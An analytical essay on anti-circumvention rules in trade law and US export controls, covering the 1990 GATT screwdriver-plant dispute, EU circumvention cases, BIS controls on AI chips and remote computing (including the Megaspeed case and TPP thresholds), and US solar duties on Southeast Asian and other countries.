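The European rule began with Japanese office machines. In the 1980s the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's predecessor, had anti-dumping duties on products such as electronic typewriters and photocopiers from Japan. Japanese manufacturers began sending parts for assembly to plants inside the Community, which critics called "screwdriver" plants. A typewriter assembled in Britain was not an import from Japan, so it escaped the duty.

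In June 1987 the EEC adopted a rule that allowed it to charge the duty on the finished machines as they left the European factory. The rule applied only if the assembler was connected to a Japanese exporter subject to the duty and had started or substantially increased assembly after the original investigation opened. The Japanese parts also had to be worth at least 50 per cent more than all the other parts combined. If the other parts were worth $100, the Japanese parts had to be worth at least $150, or 60 per cent of the total. This is equivalent to today's 60 per cent threshold, although Zhong Lun describes today's threshold as a refinement of an "earlier 50% rule".

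The GATT panel counted eight cases in which the EEC had imposed these duties by October 1988, and seven in which it had accepted "undertakings", promises by companies to use fewer Japanese parts. All involved companies linked to Japanese manufacturers. At four typewriter plants, Japanese parts made up 76 to 96 per cent of the value. Other plants, including Komatsu's excavator factory in Britain, avoided the duty by reaching 40 per cent non-Japanese parts. The rule changed what companies bought, and Japan complained that the EEC was using it to build up a European parts industry.

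Japan took the dispute to GATT, and the panel reported in March 1990. It first had to decide whether the charge was a customs duty or an internal charge. Under GATT, a government could charge customs duties at the border within agreed limits, but it could not tax imported goods more heavily than domestic ones once they had entered the country. The EEC argued that the charge was a customs duty because customs officials administered it and its purpose was to protect a duty at the border. The panel held that it was an internal charge, regardless of its name or purpose, because it applied to goods made in factories inside the EEC. The charge discriminated against imported parts because a typewriter made with European parts did not incur it.

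The EEC defended the charge under a GATT exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations". The panel read this to cover only measures that enforced obligations under those laws. The anti-dumping rules required importers of Japanese typewriters to pay a duty, but importers of parts did not have to pay it, so charging the assembled typewriter did not make anyone comply with the existing duty. The EEC wanted the exception to also cover measures against lawful actions that undermined a law's objectives. The panel reasoned that this would let governments ignore GATT's limits whenever the measures GATT allowed were not enough to achieve their aims.

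On this reasoning, a government needs separate legal authority to extend a duty to assembled goods, because doing so creates a new obligation, whereas acting against evasion enforces an existing one.

The panel did not decide whether GATT's own article on anti-dumping duties might supply that authority. The United States had suggested that it did, but the EEC had not relied on it. The panel also let the 1987 rule stand, because the rule authorised the duties without requiring them. The EEC wrote in GATT's *EEC Comments on the Panel Report* (1990) that it had asked the panel to reconsider and that the panel had refused. The WTO's *Participation in GATT Disputes (1948-1995)* lists the report as adopted. According to Crochet and Zhou, the EEC refused to amend its law but stopped using it until it introduced a new version in 1995.

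That version avoided the problem of an internal tax by moving the charge to the border, where the EU could extend a duty to imported parts or to finished goods from a third country. That version was still open to the objection that the EU was charging an anti-dumping duty on a country's goods without a full anti-dumping case against them.

### The unresolved Marrakesh decision

Governments tried to settle the question in the negotiations that created the WTO. A compromise text, the Dunkel draft, would have let them extend duties to parts for assembly inside the importing country. It would have required a new investigation for assembly in a third country, though the resulting duty could apply to imports from up to 150 days before provisional measures, instead of the usual 90. The United States wanted a direct power to act against third-country assembly. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Hong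 Kong doubted that any rule was needed. At Marrakesh in 1994, ministers adopted a decision referring the matter to the WTO's anti-dumping committee, where discussions became much less active after 2004.

In the meantime, countries wrote their own rules. Brazil introduced measures against third-country assembly in 2008, India in 2011, Australia in 2013 and Canada in 2018. China's anti-dumping regulations had long allowed its Ministry of Commerce to act against circumvention, but the ministry made its first finding only in September 2025, when it ruled that American producers had avoided a duty on one kind of optical fibre by exporting a closely related kind. It extended the duty to the substitute. The case concerned a changed product, which makes it closer to Deacero's thin rod than to a screwdriver plant, but it shows that China is now prepared to use its own anti-circumvention rule.

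### The objection that the rules punish real factories

Crochet and Zhou accept that governments should be able to act against screwdriver plants, but they object that the EU has begun to treat substantial factories the same way. Its earlier assembly cases involved products such as bicycles and lighters, whose parts could be separated again without damage. From 2021 the Commission extended duties to aluminium foil that a Chinese-owned plant in Thailand rolled and heat-treated, to glass-fibre fabric from Morocco and Turkey, and to pipe fittings that Chinese-owned companies in Malaysia cut, shaped and coated. Between December 2020 and November 2022 it opened eight investigations into processing abroad.

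According to this argument, Chinese manufacturers are moving the simpler stages of production to countries with lower costs or better access to customers, as American, European and Japanese companies did before them. The host country gains jobs, tax revenue and skills. If Europe punishes a factory there for using Chinese materials, the host country loses the investment, or its manufacturers have to buy more expensive materials elsewhere.

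The size of the duty adds to the grievance. An extended duty is normally set at the rate for "all other companies" in the original country, so a factory in Morocco can face the Chinese rate even if the Commission never calculated that factory's own dumping margin. For China, that rate is often based on surrogate prices. In the glass-fabric cases, the Commission had calculated a dumping margin of 99.7 per cent for China and only 20 per cent for Egypt.

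Defenders of the system can reply that the value and trade-pattern tests are meant to protect such factories. A plant that was already operating before the dispute should not meet the timing condition for circumvention, and one that adds enough value is exempt whatever its owner's motive. Others can change suppliers or apply for an individual exemption. Defenders can also point out that a new anti-dumping case can take up to 18 months, compared with nine for an EU circumvention inquiry. The United States told the 1990 panel that flexible production could make a duty order ineffective "within a matter of months".

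Crochet and Zhou think these protections are weak in practice. They say few companies can use the exemption because most operations in modern supply chains add less than 25 per cent. They also accuse the Commission of adjusting companies' figures until they meet the thresholds, and of finding no economic justification whenever the duty was one reason for a move. Crochet has since acted for a company that supported PGTEX Morocco in court, but the criticism of the figures has some merit, because the treatment of idle machines works against new plants. PGTEX Morocco is a poor example for their criticism about motive, because the parent's own report linked the plant to the EU investigation.

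The Turkish steel case supports Crochet and Zhou better. The mill had Turkish owners and no connection with the Indonesian producer, and it had signed its processing contract with an Italian customer before the EU's original investigation began. It also heated the slabs to more than 1,000 degrees and ran them through heavy machinery. The Commission still extended the duty. The mill won almost three years later because judges disagreed with the Commission about the meaning of "assembly". Crochet and Zhou had expected little help from the EU courts, which was too pessimistic, at least until the appeal.

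They propose that WTO members explicitly permit anti-circumvention duties, but with two limits. The first would restrict the rule to parts that can be removed from the finished product undamaged. This would exclude the glass-fibre fabric and the rolled steel, but would still cover a server, since a technician can take the accelerators out and use them in another machine. The second is a "but for" test, which would require the authorities to show that the factory would not have opened without the duty. This test would protect more of the honest investors, but it would make circumvention much harder to prove when a company has not stated its reasons in an annual report.

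## How export controls follow a chip abroad and reach rented computing

When a foundry in country B casts a valve from country A's scrap metal, the valve becomes a product of B and the duty on A's valves no longer applies. By contrast, the US Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to an item because of where or how it was made, and they usually continue to apply however often it changes hands. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists what is "subject to" the regulations: everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, foreign goods with enough American content, and certain foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software.

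Most ordinary goods subject to the regulations can go to most countries without a licence. The owner needs one only for particular combinations of item, destination, recipient and use. A restricted chip, though, may need a licence at each step. Suppose a manufacturer ships a server containing such chips from California to a dealer in Singapore, who sends it to a computing firm in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to a neighbouring firm. The first step is an export, the second a reexport and the third a transfer within a country. US law covers all three, even though no American takes part in the last two.

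The regulations also count a change in a machine's end use as a "transfer," even if the firm neither sells nor moves it. This definition became important when BIS addressed rented computing.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, but most are made in Taiwan and can be shipped to Malaysia without passing through the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a foreign-made item to American export law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. In the valve example, country A could claim authority over a valve that workers in B cast from B's own metal, because their furnace follows a design from A. The furnace's design would not matter under an origin test, which concerns only the valve and its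 materials.

BIS has expanded the foreign direct product rule several times, including in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Morrison Foerster notes that when BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced computing.

The rule can cover a chip that a Chinese company designed itself, if the company orders it from a foreign foundry that uses American tools. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre accelerators unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which exports need a licence.

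The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value, generally no more than 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for destinations under the strictest embargoes. The European assembly test also uses 25 per cent, but it requires local work to exceed that share, whereas the de minimis rule generally requires other content to make up at least three-quarters of the value.

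The server in the European example cost $260,000 to make, including $200,000 of accelerators. If the accelerators were American-made and the server's value equalled its cost, they would make up 77 per cent of that value (200,000 ÷ 260,000). To bring their share down to 25 per cent, the server would need $600,000 of other content alongside the same eight accelerators, for a total value of $800,000. No sensible manufacturer would do this, and it wouldn't help much, since BIS also controls servers that contain restricted chips. The November rule removes the de minimis exemption for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

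### A buyer's headquarters as the test

The rules on reexports and foreign-made chips give BIS authority over a chip in Malaysia, and the headquarters test determines who may have it there. The test requires a licence for advanced chips when they are "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It applies wherever the company itself is located, except in the United States.

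The test has moved between rules, which caused some of the confusion about whether it still applied. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it began on 17 November 2023 as a control on end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. BIS then declined to enforce that rule, which Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* interprets as, in effect, a return to the original end-user control. For chips already in use, the guidance offered leniency only to "bona fide operators" of data centres, and Holland & Knight (2026) noted that it did not define the phrase.

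A Chinese-owned company in California can buy restricted chips without a licence because a domestic sale is not an export. If the company then sells the chips abroad, that sale is an export, but it needs a licence only if the rules require one for the new buyer or destination. The American subsidiary of a Chinese company can therefore supply firms elsewhere that look acceptable on paper.

The test also depends on a company's formal place in a corporate group. A company can have all its customers, lenders and managers in China without having a Chinese headquarters or parent. A separate BIS rule would extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

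### Megaspeed's new owner in Singapore

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Megaspeed's history shows how much can depend on where a company is registered.

BIS released the new chip rules on 17 October 2023, a month before the headquarters test took effect. About three weeks after the rules tightened, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, one of its executives, to a newly incorporated company in Singapore. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Chris McGuire sets out this sequence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting.

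At that point, McGuire writes, Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a cloud or data-centre business. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

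C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes a press investigation that counted at least 136,000 GPUs in these imports by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites where it was installed. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, assuming that most of them are the newer and faster B200.

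Some of the chips missing from the inventory may have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia had not counted, or Megaspeed may have sold them to a permitted buyer, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Epoch AI warns that most of the allegations in its database are unproven in court, and its own smuggling estimate uses a range for Megaspeed that starts at zero. C4ADS is similarly cautious about ownership, finding that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. McGuire is more willing to say that Megaspeed diverted chips, but he also wants investigators to establish how many went to which data centres.

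The legal consequences vary a great deal with what they find.

| Possible finding | Rule at issue | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent is really in China | Headquarters test | Nearly all of the 136,000 |
| Megaspeed is Singaporean but sent the missing chips to China | Licence for reexports to China | Up to about 50,000 |
| Megaspeed is Singaporean and kept the chips in Southeast Asia, renting them to Chinese customers | None, on the usual reading of the rules before November 2026 | None |

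In the first case, even a perfect inventory would be no defence, because every chip would have gone to a company that needed a licence. In the third, almost the whole business could lawfully have served Chinese customers.

Trade law would have treated the timing of the ownership transfer differently. The EU could presume from the timing of PGTEX's Moroccan factory that the company meant to avoid the duty. The headquarters test has no such presumption, so a transfer three weeks after a new control is a reason for suspicion but does not make a Singaporean company count as Chinese under the test.

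BIS could borrow the idea by requiring any buyer that changed owners soon after a new control to prove who controls it before receiving chips. This would delay some honest firms, since many AI cloud companies are new and change owners often as they raise money. But a delay harms such a firm much less than an extended duty harms a factory, and BIS can't easily correct a mistake after the chips have arrived. The November rule's licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries now lets BIS ask for this proof.

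Nvidia also reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire names one possible supplier, Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is on the Entity List. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a company, but it has much less control over what its customers do with their servers. If the customers' sales to Megaspeed did not need a licence, BIS had no reason to review them either.

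### Renting the chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, send its data there, train a model over the internet and download the result. It doesn't need to own a chip, receive one or set up a foreign subsidiary. The operator may be a genuine Malaysian company with accurate paperwork.

For years rented computing was largely outside American export controls, because BIS defined an export as the movement of an item, software or technology. In 2009 it concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2014 opinion concerned software that people used online, and BIS reasoned that nobody had exported it because the users never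 received a copy.

That was a sensible way to treat an online accounting program, and Latham & Watkins credit it with helping the online software business grow. It worked less well once the valuable part of the service was access to thousands of restricted chips. From 2022, a Chinese company generally could not import an H100 but could use one in another country. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described this as generally permitted, with restrictions on particular users and uses.

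The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express power to license remote access, as it does exports, reexports and transfers. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it then went to a Senate committee. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version with Ron Wyden, argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access under existing law.

### Why a duty cannot reach a rented machine

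Import-duty law does not readily cover rented computing, because duties apply to imported goods. An importer declares a product, customs classifies and values it, and the duty is a percentage of that value. If an American valve maker rents time on a testing machine in country A and receives the measurements by email, it imports no goods, so customs has nothing to charge a duty on, however cheap the machine time was.

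A service can come within anti-dumping law when it leads to an imported product. In *United States v. Eurodif* (2009), the Supreme Court let the Commerce Department apply that law to uranium that a French company had enriched for American power companies. The company argued that it had sold enrichment services, but the department could treat the transaction as a sale of goods because enriched uranium arrived in the United States. Rented computing differs because the customer receives a data file and the chips stay in the data centre.

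Customs authorities sometimes supervise goods after importation, for example when an importer pays a lower tariff on condition that it uses the goods for a stated purpose, but those goods are in the authorities' own country. The anti-circumvention tests are no more useful here, because there is no assembly to measure and there may be no dumping, since the customer may be paying the full market price.

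A chip control has an advantage over a duty when computing is rented. The service may not cross a customs border, but the chips usually crossed one to reach the data centre, and American law still covers them. BIS can therefore regulate what the operator does with the chips without treating the rental as trade.

### Section 744.24 and the conditions on the chip

The November 2026 rule uses this approach. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge", in BIS's broad sense, that they will go into a data centre providing a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other D:5 countries. The data centre can be in any foreign country, and the access can be direct or indirect, so an operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a reseller that serves a Chinese customer. BIS will review applications case by case,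 with no general presumption of denial.

A seller who knows about the Chinese customers in advance needs a licence before shipping the chips. If a data centre takes on those customers later, the change of use counts as a transfer even if nobody moves a machine, and the owner, operator or other party making the change needs a licence. Morrison Foerster add that this holds whether or not the current owner took part in the original purchase. An operator that bought second-hand servers from a local dealer therefore has the same obligation as one that bought from Nvidia.

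Some data centres were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule came out. These cases may involve no new shipment or change of use, so BIS set the 90-day deadline for them, which falls on 17 February 2027. The threat to restrict future exports is serious for an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

Section 744.24 appears not to cover data centres in the United States, because it requires an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would not have this limit, because its definition covers access by a foreign person from anywhere other than the machine's location. The November rule restricts access to machines for training models, but it also removed a control on those models by abolishing the Diffusion Rule's special export classification for model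 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media user sees next, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers a large and fairly ordinary use of AI chips, but the same chips can also train a language model. If a customer rents 5,000 of them for recommendations and uses them at night for something else, the new use would need a licence, but it would be hard to detect because the operator may see only that the machines are busy.

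### Twelve million units in chips

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. For one chip, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

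So it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. That is 95 eight-accelerator servers, which would cost about $25 million at the illustrative price of $260,000 each. A B200 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s on Epoch AI's figures, so about 300 B200s would be enough. Megaspeed's 86,000 catalogued GPUs would amount to more than a hundred times the threshold even if none were faster than an H100.

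BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as one. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at one site and 400 at another. Each site alone is below the threshold, at 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, BIS counts them together as 14.2 million TPP and the operator needs a licence.

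TPP measures the speed of the chips but not how long the customer uses them. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 8,400 chip-months of computing and stays below the threshold, while one that rents 2,000 for two months gets 4,000 and exceeds it. The threshold limits the size of the cluster, which affects how quickly a developer can train a large model, but it is a poor measure of the total computing a company receives.

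A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would resemble Nvidia's A800, which was lawful because it fell just below a published limit. Training one large model this way would be awkward because the sites have no fast connection. Running a finished model would work much better, since different sites can answer different users. BIS wants to restrict both activities, but the threshold is better suited to restricting training.

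### Objections to the threshold and to BIS's view of the past

The rule is open for formal comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster has advised companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. Operators with several sites have to work out whether their sites count as linked, and the firm suggests that they consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest. Separation would reduce a cloud company's efficiency, much of which comes from moving work to whichever machines are free.

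Whether an operator needs a licence also depends on whether BIS counts its customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one operator, they use 15.8 million TPP in total but only 1.6 million each. BIS refers to "companies" in the summary of its rule, which suggests that this operator needs a licence, but to "an entity" in part of the explanation, which suggests that it does not. A cautious operator will count the customers together. It will also have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, including those that come through a reseller, because BIS expects "robust due diligence" into direct and indirect ownership.

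The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the threshold as enough computing power to train or run advanced models. It has to draw a line somewhere, and with a published number, small operators at least know that they can rent out a few dozen servers without a licence. Operators may have trouble getting the wording clarified, however, because by BIS's own account the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

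The dispute about earlier data centres could be more expensive. Morrison Foerster report that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those that gave Chinese companies remote access. If some of those deployments already needed a licence, operators and their suppliers could be liable for sales they believed were lawful.

BIS's best argument probably rests on the word "for" in the headquarters test. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips that are "for" a Chinese company, and a chip can be for a company that never takes delivery. If an operator buys 10,000 accelerators because Alibaba has agreed in advance to rent all of them, they are arguably for Alibaba. BIS can also point out that the risk is much the same whether the company owns the machines or rents them. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

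That phrase also helps the operators, because an extension covers something the existing controls did not. They can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions too, along with the House vote for a bill whose supporters believed BIS lacked the power. The operators have the better case for ordinary cloud services, where a Chinese company is one customer among many and the operator would have bought the chips anyway. BIS's case is stronger for a data centre whose owner built it around a single Chinese tenant.

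The 90-day period makes the disagreement urgent. To keep serving an existing Chinese customer above the threshold, an operator has to apply for a licence. The application is likely to show BIS how much computing the customer uses, and may lead BIS to ask when the service began. If BIS maintains that such services always needed a licence, the application may be evidence against the operator.

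## Measures against a whole intermediary country

When a government catches one workshop in country B finishing valves from country A, the importer can switch to another workshop in B. To prevent this, trade authorities sometimes make a country-wide finding, which treats all exports of a product from an intermediary country as circumventing unless a company shows otherwise. The 30 per cent duty on A's valves would then apply by default to valves from every workshop in B, including those no official has examined.

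A foundry in B that casts its own valves from local metal should not owe a duty aimed at A, so the authority usually lets companies certify that their goods are exempt. The exporter and the importer each sign a statement that the valves contain no parts from A, or few enough to stay outside the finding, and keep the records to prove it. Normally officials have to prove that a shipment circumvents the duty, but after a country-wide finding the burden of proof shifts to the company.

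The United States used this combination in 2023 against solar panels from four Southeast Asian countries. The dispute is now in its second decade and has spread to three more countries.

### Chinese solar cells finished elsewhere

Solar panels are made in four main stages. A manufacturer refines silicon into polysilicon, slices it into thin wafers, treats the wafers to make cells that generate electricity, and joins the cells into a panel, or module. American manufacturers began seeking duties on Chinese cells in 2011, and the Commerce Department issued anti-dumping and countervailing duty orders in December 2012. Chinese manufacturers responded by shifting production to other Asian countries, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department finalizes steep duties on solar imports* (2026).

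The importer Sonali Energees later asked the department about modules completed in Cambodia from Chinese wafers, and the department agreed that the 2012 orders did not cover them. A company could therefore keep slicing wafers in China, do the remaining work in Cambodia and owe no duty under those orders.

By 2022 Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which were outside the orders, were providing about 80 per cent of the American supply of solar cells and modules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Invalidation of Solar Tariff Moratorium Stayed Pending Appeal* (2025). Not all of this was displaced Chinese production, since some factories belonged to non-Chinese companies and some used wafers made outside China.

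The Commerce Department opened circumvention inquiries into all four countries on 1 April 2022 at the request of Auxin Solar, an American module maker. Morgan Lewis reports that the market "ground to a halt". The likely reason is that the department can charge duties on goods that arrive after an inquiry opens, even though it decides the case much later. An importer ordering $1 million of panels that April could not know whether it would owe nothing or a deposit of about $2.5 million, based on the default rates the department eventually applied, which came to 254 per cent of the panels' value.

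### The two-year waiver

On 6 June 2022, nine weeks after the inquiries opened, President Biden declared an emergency over the US electricity supply, citing causes that included Russia's invasion of Ukraine and extreme weather. He authorised the Commerce Department to admit cells and modules from the four countries without these duties for up to 24 months. The main solar and clean-power trade associations supported him. The head of the Solar Energy Industries Association called the waiver a "thoughtful approach" to a "paralysed" supply chain, according to PV Tech's *Biden tariff moratorium single worst policy for US solar supply chain*.

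The department arranged to refund the deposits it had collected because of the inquiries. It also required panels arriving after 15 November 2022 to be installed or used in the United States within 180 days of the waiver's end, which meant by 3 December 2024. Panels that were stored or resold instead did not qualify. This condition discouraged stockpiling of duty-free panels. It also made a customs exemption depend, as many export licences do, on what happened to the goods after they arrived.

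The waiver postponed the duties but did not stop the inquiries. It shows how hard it is to act against a whole country that supplies much of the market, because the importing country's builders and electricity customers pay part of the cost.

### The 2023 findings and their certificates

The Commerce Department published its final decision in August 2023, nearly 17 months after opening the inquiry. It had asked companies in the four countries how much they exported, examined some of them in detail, published a preliminary decision in December 2022 and held a public hearing. In the final decision, the department found circumvention in all four countries and applied each finding country-wide.

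The findings cover any cell made in one of the four countries from a Chinese wafer and shipped on its own. They cover a module only if its cells contain Chinese wafers and at least three of six other components are Chinese: the silver paste, aluminium frame, glass, backsheet, junction box and the plastic sheets that seal the cells. A wafer sliced outside China does not count as Chinese, even if its polysilicon is.

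These limits gave manufacturers some easy ways to adapt. Suppose a Thai factory makes modules with Chinese wafers, glass and frames. The glass and frames are its only two Chinese components from the list, so the finding does not cover its modules. If the factory also buys Chinese junction boxes, the duty applies to the whole value of every module. It could then escape the duty by buying one of the three components outside China, and it could keep using Chinese wafers. A Chinese group could also move its wafer-slicing to one of the four countries and keep making the polysilicon in China. Either change would be lawful and would shift some production out of China, though not necessarily into the United States.

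The department cleared only three exporters by name: Hanwha Q Cells and Jinko Solar in Malaysia, and Boviet Solar in Vietnam. Each clearance applies only when the company uses Chinese wafers from particular suppliers. Boviet's, for example, covers wafers from one trading company in Ningbo. If Boviet buys Chinese wafers from anyone else, it has to rely on the component rule like its competitors.

The department also penalised 22 companies for failing to cooperate, most of them for not answering its first questionnaire in time. It applied "adverse facts available", filling gaps in the evidence with assumptions unfavourable to the company, and concluded that all 22 were circumventing. The preliminary decision had cleared one of them, New East Solar in Cambodia. The company lost that clearance when the department could not verify its submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Reaches Final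 Affirmative Circumvention Findings for Solar Products*. The department says the company refused to take part in the verification.

The U.S. Department of Commerce created three certificates for other companies. One was for shipments that qualified for the president's waiver, one for shipments from a cleared exporter using an approved wafer supplier, and one for shipments with too few Chinese components to be covered by the finding. The 22 uncooperative companies could use only the waiver certificate, though they could ask the department to reconsider at the next annual review.

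The exporter and the importer must each sign a certificate, and a deliberate false statement is a crime. The exporter signs by the date of shipment and sends the importer supporting records, such as invoices and production logs. The importer signs by the time it files the customs entry, and uploads both certificates. Customs brokers and freight companies cannot sign for either company, so responsibility stays with the companies that made the deal. The exporter and importer must keep the records for at least five years, and longer if there is litigation. If they cannot support a certificate, the importer has to pay deposits on the shipments concerned and may lose the right to certify in future.

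When a shipment lacks a valid certificate, the department applies the rate it has calculated for the exporter under the Chinese orders or, if there is none, the rate of the Chinese company that supplied the wafers. It applies the highest duty, a China-wide anti-dumping rate of 238.95 per cent plus a countervailing rate of 15.24 per cent, only if neither company has a rate. An unexamined Thai factory can therefore owe a duty that officials calculated without its own prices.

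### A court ruling on the waiver

Because the waiver lasted until June 2024, the findings had little immediate effect on most imports. In December 2023 Auxin and Concept Clean Energy, an American company that designs solar structures, challenged the Commerce Department's rule implementing the waiver. They argued that the section of the Tariff Act of 1930 on which the waiver relied did not cover solar panels, though they did not dispute that there was an emergency.

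That section lets a president waive duties in an emergency on "food, clothing, and medical, surgical, and other supplies" for relief work. The government argued that "other supplies" could cover anything needed to relieve the particular emergency. Auxin replied that the words came at the end of a list and had to mean something similar to medical and surgical supplies. No court had interpreted the provision before. In August 2025, in *Auxin Solar, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Timothy Reif of the US Court of International Trade agreed with the two companies that the section did not authorise duty-free solar panels.

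The government may therefore have to collect duties on two years of imports. pv magazine's *US trade court orders retroactive solar duties on Southeast Asian imports* (2025) quotes an estimate of $54 billion from a report that favours collecting the duties. The government moved to drop its own appeal in February 2026, as the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Auxin Solar Inc. v. US* (2026) records, but developers, manufacturers and trade associations are continuing theirs. Collection remains suspended during those appeals, according to K&L Gates' *Retroactive Solar Duty Exposure Remains Unresolved as Federal Circuit Appeal Proceeds* (2026), and nobody has had to pay yet.

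K&L Gates expects the next disputes to be about who pays the duties. Many of the panels are already part of working power stations, some of which have changed owners. An importer that relied on a presidential proclamation could face a bill larger than the original price of the panels, and may try to pass it on to its supplier, its customer or an insurer.

### New duties on seven countries

In 2025 the United States issued separate anti-dumping and countervailing duty orders on solar cells from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Unlike the circumvention findings, these orders apply regardless of Chinese content, because they rest on dumping or subsidies in the four countries and on harm to American manufacturers. A Thai manufacturer, for example, can no longer avoid duties by switching to wafers made outside China.

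By then, a group of American manufacturers had petitioned for duties on solar imports from India, Indonesia and Laos. The group includes First Solar, Mission Solar and Hanwha Qcells, whose Malaysian affiliate was one of the three exporters cleared in 2023. The Commerce Department set the final duty rates on 11 September 2026.

| Country | Dumping margin | Countervailing duty | Highest combined rate |
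|---|---|---|---|
| India | 123.04% | 126.09% | 249.13% |
| Indonesia | 94.36% | 73.2–173.7% | 268.06% |
| Laos | 65.43% | 82.03–153.67% | 219.10% |

The combined rates slightly overstate the deposit an importer pays, because the department reduces the anti-dumping deposit to account for subsidies that the countervailing duty already offsets. For India, this lowers the anti-dumping deposit to 107.17 per cent and the total deposit to about 233 per cent. The Indian dumping margin is also an unfavourable assumption rather than a measurement. Ojha (2026), in *US finalises AD/CVD duties on solar cell imports*, reports that the department based it on adverse facts available and applied it to every Indian producer.

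The US International Trade Commission then found that the imports were harming American industry, and the Commerce Department issued the duty orders in November (Law360's *Commerce Orders India, Indonesia, Laos Solar Cell Duties*). Importers have had to pay deposits since 5 November. Makhana Mornings' *US issues solar-duty orders covering Indian-made cells* (2026) explains that the duties depend on where the cells were made, regardless of where the modules are assembled. A module assembled in a third country from Indian cells is therefore subject to the duty, which closes an obvious way around the orders before importers have had much time to use it. The orders don't cover a module assembled in India from another country's cells, although an older order may.

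The cases are good evidence that duties on one country push some production into the next, but they do not show how much of the trade with each new country resulted from that shift. Indian companies such as Premier Energies have their own reasons to make solar cells, and India would probably have developed an export industry without any American duty on China. The petitioners expect more production to move, and after the September decision their lawyer, Tim Brightbill, promised to pursue "bad actors" wherever they went next.

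The United States opened an inquiry into the four Southeast Asian countries more than nine years after it imposed duties on China. It put separate duties on them three years later, and reached India, Indonesia and Laos just over a year after that. The cases are getting faster, but a manufacturer that moves early can still sell for some years before the next duty takes effect.

### A licence requirement for five countries

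The November 2026 chip rule also acts against whole intermediary countries by requiring sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The requirement applies whether or not the buyer has any connection with China, and is separate from the rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. American solar measures also targeted Malaysia and Thailand in 2023 and 2025, and Indonesia in 2026.

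In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains its choice of the five countries by their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but later it calls the risk "unacceptable". A risk can be above normal and still be acceptable, particularly if the normal risk is low. A government can't tell from either phrase what level of diversion put its country on the list, or how far diversion would have to fall for the country to be removed.

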